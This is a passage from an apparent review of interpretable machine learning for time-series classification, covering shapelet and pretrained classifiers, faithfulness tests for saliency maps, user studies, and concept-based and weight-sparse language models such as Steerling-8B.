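| Random dilated shapelet transform | Shapelets | 7.38 |
| Mantis | Pretrained | 8.07 |
| SoftShape | Network over segments | 9.20 |
| InceptionTime | Deep networks | 9.41 |
| MOMENT | Pretrained | 17.58 |

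The best pretrained models have therefore overtaken the older ensembles, and the random dilated shapelet transform still ranks above several newer networks. These rankings need some caution because researchers on this team also developed UniShape and SoftShape, and the store of examples includes training series, though not test series, from the UCR archive. Ranks also don't show whether first and fifth place are half a point or five points apart.

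Pretraining helps much less without fine-tuning. O'Rourke and colleagues used Mantis, its successor MantisV2 and MOMENT as fixed feature extractors and gave their output to TabPFN. The three averaged between 84.5% and 85.9% accuracy, below the 87.4% from 100 random filters. With 10,000 filters, their method matched HIVE-COTE 2.0 at 90.0% on 92 datasets, where the shapelet transform reached 87.1%. *TimEE* (2026) presents another model that needs no fine-tuning. The model tied with InceptionTime for first on a measure of how well classifiers rank cases, ahead of the existing pretrained models. The comparison didn't include HIVE-COTE or any shapelet classifier.

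Some recent models aim to be both accurate and readable. *Abstracted Shapes as Tokens* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents VQShape, a pretrained model that describes series from different fields with one shared set of simple shapes. The paper reports that classifiers built on these shapes perform comparably to specialist models. The INSHAPE and TimeSliver papers also report high accuracy, but both models contain a convolutional component that a person can't read.

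Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The large comparisons from 2024 and 2026 don't provide this information because they include neither a short shapelet tree nor a classifier that uses only SAX words. They show how much shapelet and symbolic methods have improved in general, but not how much accuracy people currently give up by using a model they can follow.

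### Why averages mislead

An average over 100 datasets is a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them. O'Rourke and colleagues also gave TabPFN the raw values of each series, as if every time point were an unrelated column in a table. Its accuracy on 90 datasets averaged 84.7%, compared with 90.0% for HIVE-COTE, but on ChlorineConcentration it reached 96.6% and HIVE-COTE 76.9%. The ranks in *Bake off redux* also vary by type of data. Among eight classifiers, the random dilated shapelet transform had an average rank of 3.26 on human activity and 5.29 on spectra.

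How much accuracy a readable model loses depends mostly on whether its features match what separates the classes. ShapeletSim is an artificial dataset in which both classes are random noise, but one also contains a short triangular pulse at a random position. TabPFN performed at chance on the raw values and was almost perfect with 1,000 random filters. But a single shapelet, the triangle, describes the whole difference between the classes, so a readable model should lose almost no accuracy if the search finds that shapelet.

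In recordings of women and men saying "nine", the two groups differ mainly in pitch. Two women can have the same pitch but very different waveforms, so a shapelet cut from one recording may match the other badly. A time-domain model would need many patterns to cover all the voices. A rule that compares the energy in the usual pitch ranges of men's and women's voices would be short and might work well, although nobody has reported its accuracy. The loss of accuracy in this case would come from representing the sound as a waveform, not from requiring a readable rule.

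In FreqSum, an artificial dataset from the TimeSliver experiments, the label depends on the sum of two frequencies in different channels, so a model must combine information across channels. One shapelet can recognise one frequency in one channel, but that isn't enough to determine the label, so a shapelet model needs a pattern for each frequency that may occur. The rule itself is simple once the two frequencies have been measured. Averages over the UCR archive don't show this problem, because its series have only one channel.

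Other combinations are hard to find even with the right features. Suppose a trace belongs to class A if exactly one of two channels contains a peak, and all four combinations are equally common. No weighted sum of the two peaks can separate the classes, but a tree with two levels can. The usual shapelet search would miss this tree because splitting on either channel alone leaves an even mixture of classes on both sides, so the information gain is zero. Rudin criticises methods that add conditions one at a time for this kind of failure, and favours algorithms that search for the best complete set of rules. These algorithms are much slower but can return a model that is just as short.

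## How explanations are tested, and whether they help people

Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy against the labels in a test set, but they have no record of how a trained network reached its output against which to check an explanation. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each test rests on an assumption that may be wrong.

### Planted patterns

One approach is to create data with a known answer.

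1. Generate background series, such as random noise.
2. Add a pattern that determines the class, and record its position.
3. Train a network until it is almost always right.
4. Compare the network's heat maps with the recorded positions.

The comparison assumes that the network uses the whole pattern and nothing else. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) object that a network may need only part of the pattern and may use information outside it.

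Suppose a series has ten points, all zero except one, which is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. After z-normalisation, the peak in class A becomes 3 and the other nine points become −0.33. The signs are reversed in class B. A network could therefore tell the classes apart from any of the flat points. If it did, a faithful heat map would highlight those points and fail the test, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the peak would pass.

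Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (2023) by writing the classifier themselves. Their program looks only for a pattern they chose, so they know what a faithful map should show. They ran six such tests on SHAP and on their own explainer, LASTS, which compares a series with similar artificial ones that the classifier labels differently. LASTS had the lower median error in four. But a hand-written program is much simpler than the networks people want explained.

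Even when the rule behind a label is known, there can be more than one correct explanation. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, build datasets from logical rules. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, A alone is enough to justify the label, but a complete list of relevant inputs contains both. Whoever designs the test has to decide which of these to count as correct. On these datasets, many attribution methods also gave scores above zero to inputs that have no bearing on the label, so a small positive score doesn't show that an input matters.

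### Masking, retraining and stability

A masking test can be run on data without a planted pattern. The tester ranks the time points by attribution, replaces the top-ranked ones step by step, and records how quickly the classifier's output falls. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty series and restoring the top-ranked points first. Spinnato and colleagues ran both tests on 15 datasets, replacing points with the series' average. LASTS and SHAP were almost tied, with average ranks of 1.53 and 1.47 in each test.

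As with occlusion, the output may fall because the masked series is unlike the training data, rather than because masking removed useful information. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two peaks is enough for the prediction, masking one leaves the output unchanged, so that peak wrongly appears unimportant.

Removing and retraining, known as ROAR, is meant to solve the problem of strange inputs. The tester masks the top-ranked points in both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy drops. But the new network may work differently from the old one. Suppose the original network used only the first of the two peaks, and a faithful map highlights it. When that peak is masked, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy stays high and the map appears wrong. Turbé and colleagues conclude that retraining measures properties of the dataset,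 such as redundancy, more than it explains the original network. The positions of the masked points can also reveal the class, as they may have in the TimeSliver experiments.

Stability tests check whether similar series get similar explanations. For each series, Spinnato and colleagues found its nearest neighbour and measured the average difference between the two heat maps. LASTS was more stable than SHAP on 14 of the 15 datasets. Stability matters because a doctor would have trouble using a map that changed completely between two nearly identical heartbeats. But a stable map isn't necessarily faithful to the network. A program that always coloured the middle of the trace would be perfectly stable, and if a network switches from one cue to another between two similar heartbeats, a faithful map has to change too.

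### Six methods on three networks

Turbé and colleagues wanted a masking test that avoided both unfamiliar inputs and retraining, so they trained the networks on partly masked series from the start. In each training batch, they replaced up to 80% of the time points with random numbers, in blocks of up to seven points. The masked series in the test then resembled the training data. However, the test can't be used on networks already trained without masking.

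They used three datasets:

- artificial series of the same kind as FreqSum, with six channels of 500 points
- FordA, a single-channel UCR dataset from a car subsystem, with 3,601 training and 1,320 test series, where the task is to detect an anomaly
- 6,877 ECGs with 12 leads, each reduced to one average beat per lead, of which 1,857 show right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right side of the heart

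On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer. They tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and four methods based on Shapley values. Shapley sampling estimates these values from a random selection of input orders, and KernelShap estimates them by fitting a linear model. GradShap uses gradients and DeepLiftShap uses DeepLIFT, both with 50 baselines drawn from the data.

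If S is the network's probability for the class, the relative drop after masking is

drop = (S(original) − S(masked)) / S(original)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 is a drop of 0.5. Turbé and colleagues masked the points with positive scores, highest first, and plotted the drop against the share of all points masked. The area under this curve, T, is large if masking a few points removes most of the probability. They also masked the lowest positive scores first, which gives an area B that should be small, and combined the two:

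F1 = T(1 − B) / (T + 1 − B)

This is half the usual harmonic mean, so the best possible value is 0.5. The table shows T, with randomly assigned scores for comparison.

| Network and data | DeepLIFT | DeepLiftShap | GradShap | Integrated gradients | KernelShap | Shapley sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, artificial | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
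| LSTM, FordA | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.181 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, artificial | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| Convolutional, ECG | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, artificial | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.407 |
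| Transformer, FordA | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.650 | 0.248 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.150 | 0.619 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling came first or joint first in eight of the nine rows, but it was also the slowest method. Integrated gradients came second for the LSTM. DeepLiftShap usually came second for the convolutional network, though it came first there on all three datasets by the F1 measure. KernelShap did worse than random scores in four rows.

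The design of the test may have given Shapley sampling some advantage, because both the method and the test replace inputs and measure how the output changes, although they use different replacement values.

The size of the scores was less reliable than their order. If some points hold 40% of a map's positive attribution, masking them should cause 40% of the drop that results from masking all the positive points. None of the methods met this standard on any of the networks. A reader can therefore assume that a dark stretch matters more than a pale one, but not that a score twice as high means it matters twice as much.

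For one ECG, four of the methods produced very different maps of the same transformer. The map from Shapley sampling marked a compact region that cardiologists use to diagnose right bundle branch block. It also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although other diagnostic criteria use other leads. A hospital could act on such a finding, for example by checking what happens when that electrode is loose.

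Changing the classifier also affects scores on tests with an assumed right answer. On the ECG benchmark that treats the main spike as correct, TimeX scored 0.472 and integrated gradients 0.418 in the comparison described earlier. In an additional experiment with a convolutional network as the classifier, *ShapeX* reports 0.640 for TimeX and 0.495 for integrated gradients. TimeX's lead nearly tripled, from 0.054 to 0.145.

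### Why the criteria disagree

Two careful tests of the same explanations can still rank them in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example, which works equally well for a trace cut into four segments. The model's score for the complete input is 20. Removing one segment lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the segment. Three explanations compete, and three common criteria judge them:

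- *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the attribution scores serve as predictions of these drops.
- *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the two top-ranked segments remain, so a low value is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those two segments are removed, so a high value is better.

| Attribution for the four segments | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
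| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one segment, but its two top segments alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20.

Shanklin and two colleagues argue that this is not measurement error, because a heat map can be read in several ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on the dark segments, that those segments are enough for the prediction, or that the scores predict the effect of each removal. An explanation can be right under one reading and wrong under another. The researchers rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in what the explanation is taken to mean, which altered inputs are used to check it, and how the results are combined.

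On this view, the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose. The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit use figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

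Similarly, a doctor who suspects a loose electrode needs to know what happens without that segment, which is closer to comprehensiveness. The argument is convincing, but unless developers have to justify their choice of criterion, they can pick whichever one favours their method. The four-segment example also proves only that such reversals are possible, not that they are common.

### Testing models that are readable by design

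In a linear model over shapelets, changing a distance or match score changes the logit by exactly that change multiplied by its weight. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction at the level of the features, and a test at that level can only reveal a programming error.

Readers usually see the shapelet drawn over the series at its best match. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) describes shapelets as closely related to saliency maps because both are visual explanations. The drawing works as a heat map, and it can fail the tests used for heat maps.

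If the shapelet is 0, 2, 0 and the series is 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, the program finds a perfect match at the first bump and highlights it. If a tester replaces that bump with zeros, the program finds the second one, so the distance remains 0 and the label stays the same. By a masking test, the highlighted stretch is irrelevant. The model's arithmetic is correct, but the highlighting suggests that the label depends on one particular bump.

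A little noise can also make the highlight jump across the trace while hardly changing the logit. This can happen when the distances at the two bumps are close, such as 0.10 and 0.11, because the noise can reverse their order.

In these models, a planted pattern tests the search rather than the explanation. A shapelet tree displays the shapelet it uses, even if that isn't the planted one, so a mismatch shows that the search found a different cue.

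Heat maps, like shapelet drawings, can't show that a pattern is missing, so Spinnato and colleagues added rules to LASTS. For one normal heartbeat, the rule was that the trace contains two particular patterns. Under the contrasting rule, a trace with the first pattern but not the second is a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A shapelet classifier could present its reasons in the same form without a separate explainer.

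### Whether heat maps help people predict a model

None of these tests involve the people who read the explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment so far on whether a more faithful heat map helps people better understand a time series classifier. Earlier experiments mostly used images, in which people can often recognise the object without any explanation.

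The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves of 200 points, each a random walk with a peak or a valley of 30 points added at a random place. A simulated AI assigned class A to peaks and class B to valleys. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heat map to know where to look. The map covered exactly the right stretch for one group and was shifted sideways for the others, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

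Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves and learned the answer after each one. They then predicted another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Map in the right place | Participants | Average correct | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

With 70% overlap, people did 14.6 percentage points worse than with a perfect map (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). Lowering the overlap to 55% made little further difference because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

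The result for the perfect map is more worrying. The rule was very simple and the map was completely faithful, but only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly. Of those 23, nine described the wrong pattern and two reported none. Across all groups, 23 people wrote only about the colours and didn't mention the curve. The heat map showed people where to look on the curve, but many never worked out which pattern mattered. A shapelet would have shown them the peak, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with shapelets.

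People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps. Self-ratings correlated with performance only when the map was perfect, and that correlation was weak to moderate.

The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of a heat map over no explanation, because every group saw a map. The participants also had no expertise, whereas a cardiologist might recognise the highlighted shape immediately. The only error in the maps was a sideways shift, whereas real attributions have other kinds of error, and the scores in Turbé and colleagues' table can't be converted into a percentage of overlap.

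### Few other studies

Few other studies have tested explanations of time series models with people, and several of those measured opinions instead of performance. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said that a LIME explanation helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases, and a SHAP one in 82 of 200. Without an explanation, they said they understood it in 7 of 200. The difference is large, but Baer and colleagues' results show why such answers are weak evidence of understanding.

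*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) measured how well people could predict changes in a forecasting model's output when its input changed, using 160 participants and a control group. The explanations, based on a version of LIME, were significantly more effective for people without a computer science background. The study tested forecasting, so its results may not carry over to classification. *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs* (Neves, Folgado and colleagues, 2021) also included a user study, on the potential of visual explanations for ECG classifiers.

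Explanations can also take the form of examples, such as prototypes and counterfactuals. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) evaluates such examples with end users and warns against expecting high accuracy, partly because people find time series hard to interpret. It cites an earlier study outside time series in which examples helped non-experts judge correctly. In an unfamiliar field, however, people had great difficulty with the model's mistakes, and spotting mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

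Spinnato and colleagues considered an experiment with people too hard, so they used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead. They gave it a few of LASTS's artificial examples to label the original series. On average, it did better with these examples than with randomly chosen real series. This shows that the examples contain useful information, but the classifier compares 96 numbers at once, so it is a poor substitute for a doctor looking at a curve.

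### Fewer points to look at

If people struggle with time series, one remedy is to show them simpler ones. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, keep a few points of a series and join them with straight lines. They judge the result by two measures:

- *Complexity* is the share of the original points that remain. Keeping 12 of 100 gives 0.12.
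- *Loyalty* is the share of series that the classifier labels the same way before and after simplification.

Loyalty can be high by luck. If a classifier labels 90% of heartbeats normal, a simplification that turns every trace into a "normal" one has a loyalty of 0.90. The researchers therefore also report a corrected version,

kappa loyalty = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

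which is zero in this example.

One study compared four simplification algorithms on convolutional networks for 28 UCR datasets, all with series shorter than 200 points. One of them, the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, draws a line from the first point to the last and finds the point furthest from it. If that distance is above a threshold, the algorithm keeps the point and repeats the process on both sides. Optimal simplification, which is slower, minimises the squared error plus a penalty for each line.

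| Algorithm | Points kept at 80% loyalty | Points kept at 95% loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal simplification | 12% | 22% |
| Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | 12% | 26% |
| Visvalingam–Whyatt | 14% | 25% |
| Bottom-up | 19% | 39% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. For one version of Gun-Point, which separates old actors from young ones, two straight lines were enough for 95% loyalty. For Adiac, which has 37 classes, the same algorithm needed 138 lines for series of 176 points, which barely simplifies them.

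Loyalty has the same weakness as other tests that alter the input. The network may give the simplified curve the same label for a different reason, and a series made of straight lines is unlike most of the network's training data. The simplified curve also doesn't show which of its lines matter.

Marti-Perez and colleagues intended the simplified series for people but tested them on the language model GPT-4.1. They gave it four simplified examples of each class and asked it to predict the network's labels for 50 other series. Its best accuracy averaged 82%, with 39% of the points kept. On ECG200, 12 lines were enough to preserve 95% of the labels, but GPT-4.1 did best with 53, so the simplest curve that preserved the labels was not the easiest for the model to learn from.

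## Building interpretability into language models

A large language model computes a hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers, for each position in a text. For every token y (a word or part of one) in the vocabulary, its last layer computes a logit h · W_y, the dot product of h with a learned row of numbers for that token. This last step is as simple as a linear classifier over shapelets, but the entries of h have no meaning a person could name.

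Most researchers look for that meaning after training. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. This is post-hoc explanation, because the language model doesn't use the dictionary when it produces text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random baselines match trained autoencoders on some common tests. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells an alternative.

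The alternative is to fix a list of concepts before training and make the model use them. *From Found to Designed* (2026) contrasts such designed concepts with concepts found in a model after training. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push a network to develop parts that people can understand. Two equally accurate networks can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. With a fixed list, every training run at least uses the same concepts, although the scores can still differ.

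### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck is a layer with one neuron per named concept, and the model has to make its prediction through this layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers this way in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*.

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A model that measures how similar two texts are scores every training text on every concept.
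3. A pretrained language model learns to reproduce these scores in the bottleneck layer.
4. A linear layer adds up the weighted concepts to give a logit for each class.

On four datasets, accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below to 0.3 points above that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The concepts produce the label and have plain English names. Each dataset has 208 to 476 concepts, though a penalty pushes most of their weights towards zero. However, a person can recompute the distance to a shapelet with a calculator, while only the network can compute a review's score for "overpriced".

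Writing text takes far more than a few hundred concepts. For a version that generates text, Sun and colleagues used the dataset's labels, such as four kinds of news, as concepts and added a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept neurons. Most of what the model writes therefore has to come from the unnamed neurons. These can also learn the topic, which leaves the concept neurons with little effect. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make it fail.

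Sun and colleagues tested the result by setting one named neuron to a high value and checking whether the generated text matched that neuron's concept. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is low when another language model predicts the text well.

| Dataset | Steering worked, with the extra training | Steering worked, without it | Perplexity, concept model | Perplexity, ordinary model |
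|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The second column shows a risk of adding readable neurons to a black box. The concept neurons there detected the right topic almost perfectly but often failed to control the text. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity small because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500, but perplexity doubled on Yelp.

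### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, according to its announcement (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). The company trained the 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in by order of confidence instead of from left to right.

To get its concepts, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, clustered the tags and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 named concepts, and a smaller network then labelled the whole training corpus with them. The model also learns 101,196 unnamed concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h. The concept module rewrites the hidden state as

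h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where kᵢ and Kᵢ are the activation and direction of a named concept, uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of an unnamed one, and ε is whatever remains. The logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the token is "goal". The concept "sports" has an activation of 0.9, and its direction adds 2 to the token's logit per unit of activation, so it contributes 1.8. "Law" contributes 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. If the unnamed concepts add 1.0 and the remainder adds 0.3, the logit is 3.0. As in RETAIN, the contributions sum exactly to the logit, but a black box (here a 32-layer transformer) computes the activations.

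The split is exact by definition, because the remainder ε is h minus the other two parts. It would be exact even if random directions replaced the concepts. Deleting the concept module from the finished model and passing h directly to the last layer would also produce the same text.

A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The training works against this by randomly dropping part of the remainder, so that the last layer has to rely on the concepts, and by penalising the unnamed concepts for failing to reconstruct what the named ones leave out. After the main stages of training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts contributed 1, the unnamed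 ones 7 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 89%, although the named concepts would contribute only a ninth of the total.

Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the remainder in a smaller model, but decided to keep it. Without the remainder, every contribution came from a concept, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%.

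The names themselves fit the concepts fairly well. People who saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept recognised a clear idea in 55% of cases and found the list incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. Each token uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. A 20-token sentence can therefore have up to 3,200 contributions, so the published explanations add them up over a passage and show the largest.

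### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user will tolerate. If a score implies that removing a word lowers the logit by 2, and removing it lowers the logit by 1.5, the error is 0.5. *Validity* means that the model has been trained on the altered states that the intervention creates. Turbé and colleagues met this condition by training their networks on partly masked series.

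For concepts, agreement is exact only when the remainder is held fixed. In the example, setting "sports" to zero then lowers the logit by 1.8. If the program recomputed the remainder, the change would cancel out. In practice, the team steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers, and the later layers respond in ways that the sum doesn't predict.

This kind of steering also showed why validity matters. The model's first stage of training included no such additions, and in a test, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The team then trained the model on examples with added directions. In a controlled comparison, this raised the concept expression score only from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, but raised the text quality score from 0.99 to 1.14.

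Steerling-8B has a natural baseline for input words, the mask token, because masked tokens appear throughout a diffusion model's training. This is an advantage over using a row of zeros. But Madsen and colleagues compute the scores with integrated gradients, which also uses points between the mask and the real word. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, not on the states along it as they say, because no training text contains a half-masked word.

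Even when masked inputs are valid, attribution scores may not match the effect of masking. In the earlier example where either of two peaks is enough, the integrated gradients scores are off by 0.5, even for a network trained on many masked peaks. The team tracked four interpretability measures during training, but none of them tests whether the scores for input words predict the effect of masking those words.

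### The cost in performance

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models with and without it, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. For the left-to-right models, the loss fell with computation C roughly as C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it.

The team describes the effect as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. Taken literally, the two exponents would mean that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. The team's more modest explanation is that the smallest models look unusually bad because the list of concepts stays the same size, taking up about 89% of their parameters but 4% of Steerling-8B's. The results are good evidence that the penalty shrinks at first, but they don't establish how large it is at 8 billion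 parameters.

The benchmark results can't settle that either, because the other models come from different groups and used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
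| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the average of the other models. Afterwards it scored about 12 points below, on a different set of tests. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, was 21 points ahead. Some of the gap is unrelated to concepts, since the team admits it masked too much text late in training and included too little mathematics and code. All the models in the table are far behind the best current ones.

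The team also claims that interpretability improves with scale. In the small models, all four measures improved with more computation. But one of them, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, worsened when the team trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, rising from 1.55 to 2.86.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Concept leakage means that a concept's activation contains information not reflected in its name. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. The concept's score still correctly predicts the effect of changing the activation, so the attribution passes the test of agreement. But a reader who sees "sports" at the top of the list won't suspect that gender affected the output.

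Sun and colleagues' classifiers probably leak because of a step they call concept correction, which sets a concept's training score to zero in every text outside the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. An enthusiastic review that complains about the prices therefore counts as not mentioning them. The neuron called "overpriced" learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which includes information about the class the classifier has to predict.

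| Dataset | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction also removes real errors in the automatic scores, so the gain doesn't measure leakage alone. Still, the concept model matches the black box only after the class labels have shaped its concepts. Another experiment also suggests leakage. Switching off the "overpriced" neuron changed the model's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews, and a separate language model found a complaint about prices in 2,162 of them. In the other 564, either that language model missed the complaint or the neuron was responding to something else.

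Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by replacing the predicted activations with the correct labels for part of the training. When they phased out the correct labels completely in a test on a smaller model, performance hardly changed, but a language model's rating of how well the concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when correct labels remained in half of the cases. Evidently, the concepts can drift from their names when the correct labels are phased out.

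This rating, 3.77 for Steerling-8B before instruction training, is based only on the tokens that a concept raises most, so it doesn't measure leakage directly. If "sports" strongly raised "match" and "team" and slightly raised "he", it would still get a high rating. Neither team reports a direct test, which could use texts that are equally about sport to check whether the activation of "sports" reveals the gender of the people in them.

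### Sparse weights instead of named concepts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without choosing names in advance. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can trace them.

The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

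1. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It finds the opening mark, copies its type to the end of the text, and so predicts the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The attention weight does explain the prediction here, because the researchers also know what the key and the value contain.

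Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. If the signal is 1 at a bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same error. Few explanations in this field have predicted an error that nobody had seen before.

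The parts of these circuits produce the output, at least on the chosen tasks, since removing them severely damages performance. This test has a weakness by Madsen and colleagues' standard of validity, because the model was never trained with most of its nodes frozen. Gao and colleagues accept that the test isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness. Some nodes have a clear meaning because they do one thing across all the training data, but others have further roles that a name based on a single task would hide. The team took about a day to work out each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple.

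*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, extends the idea to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

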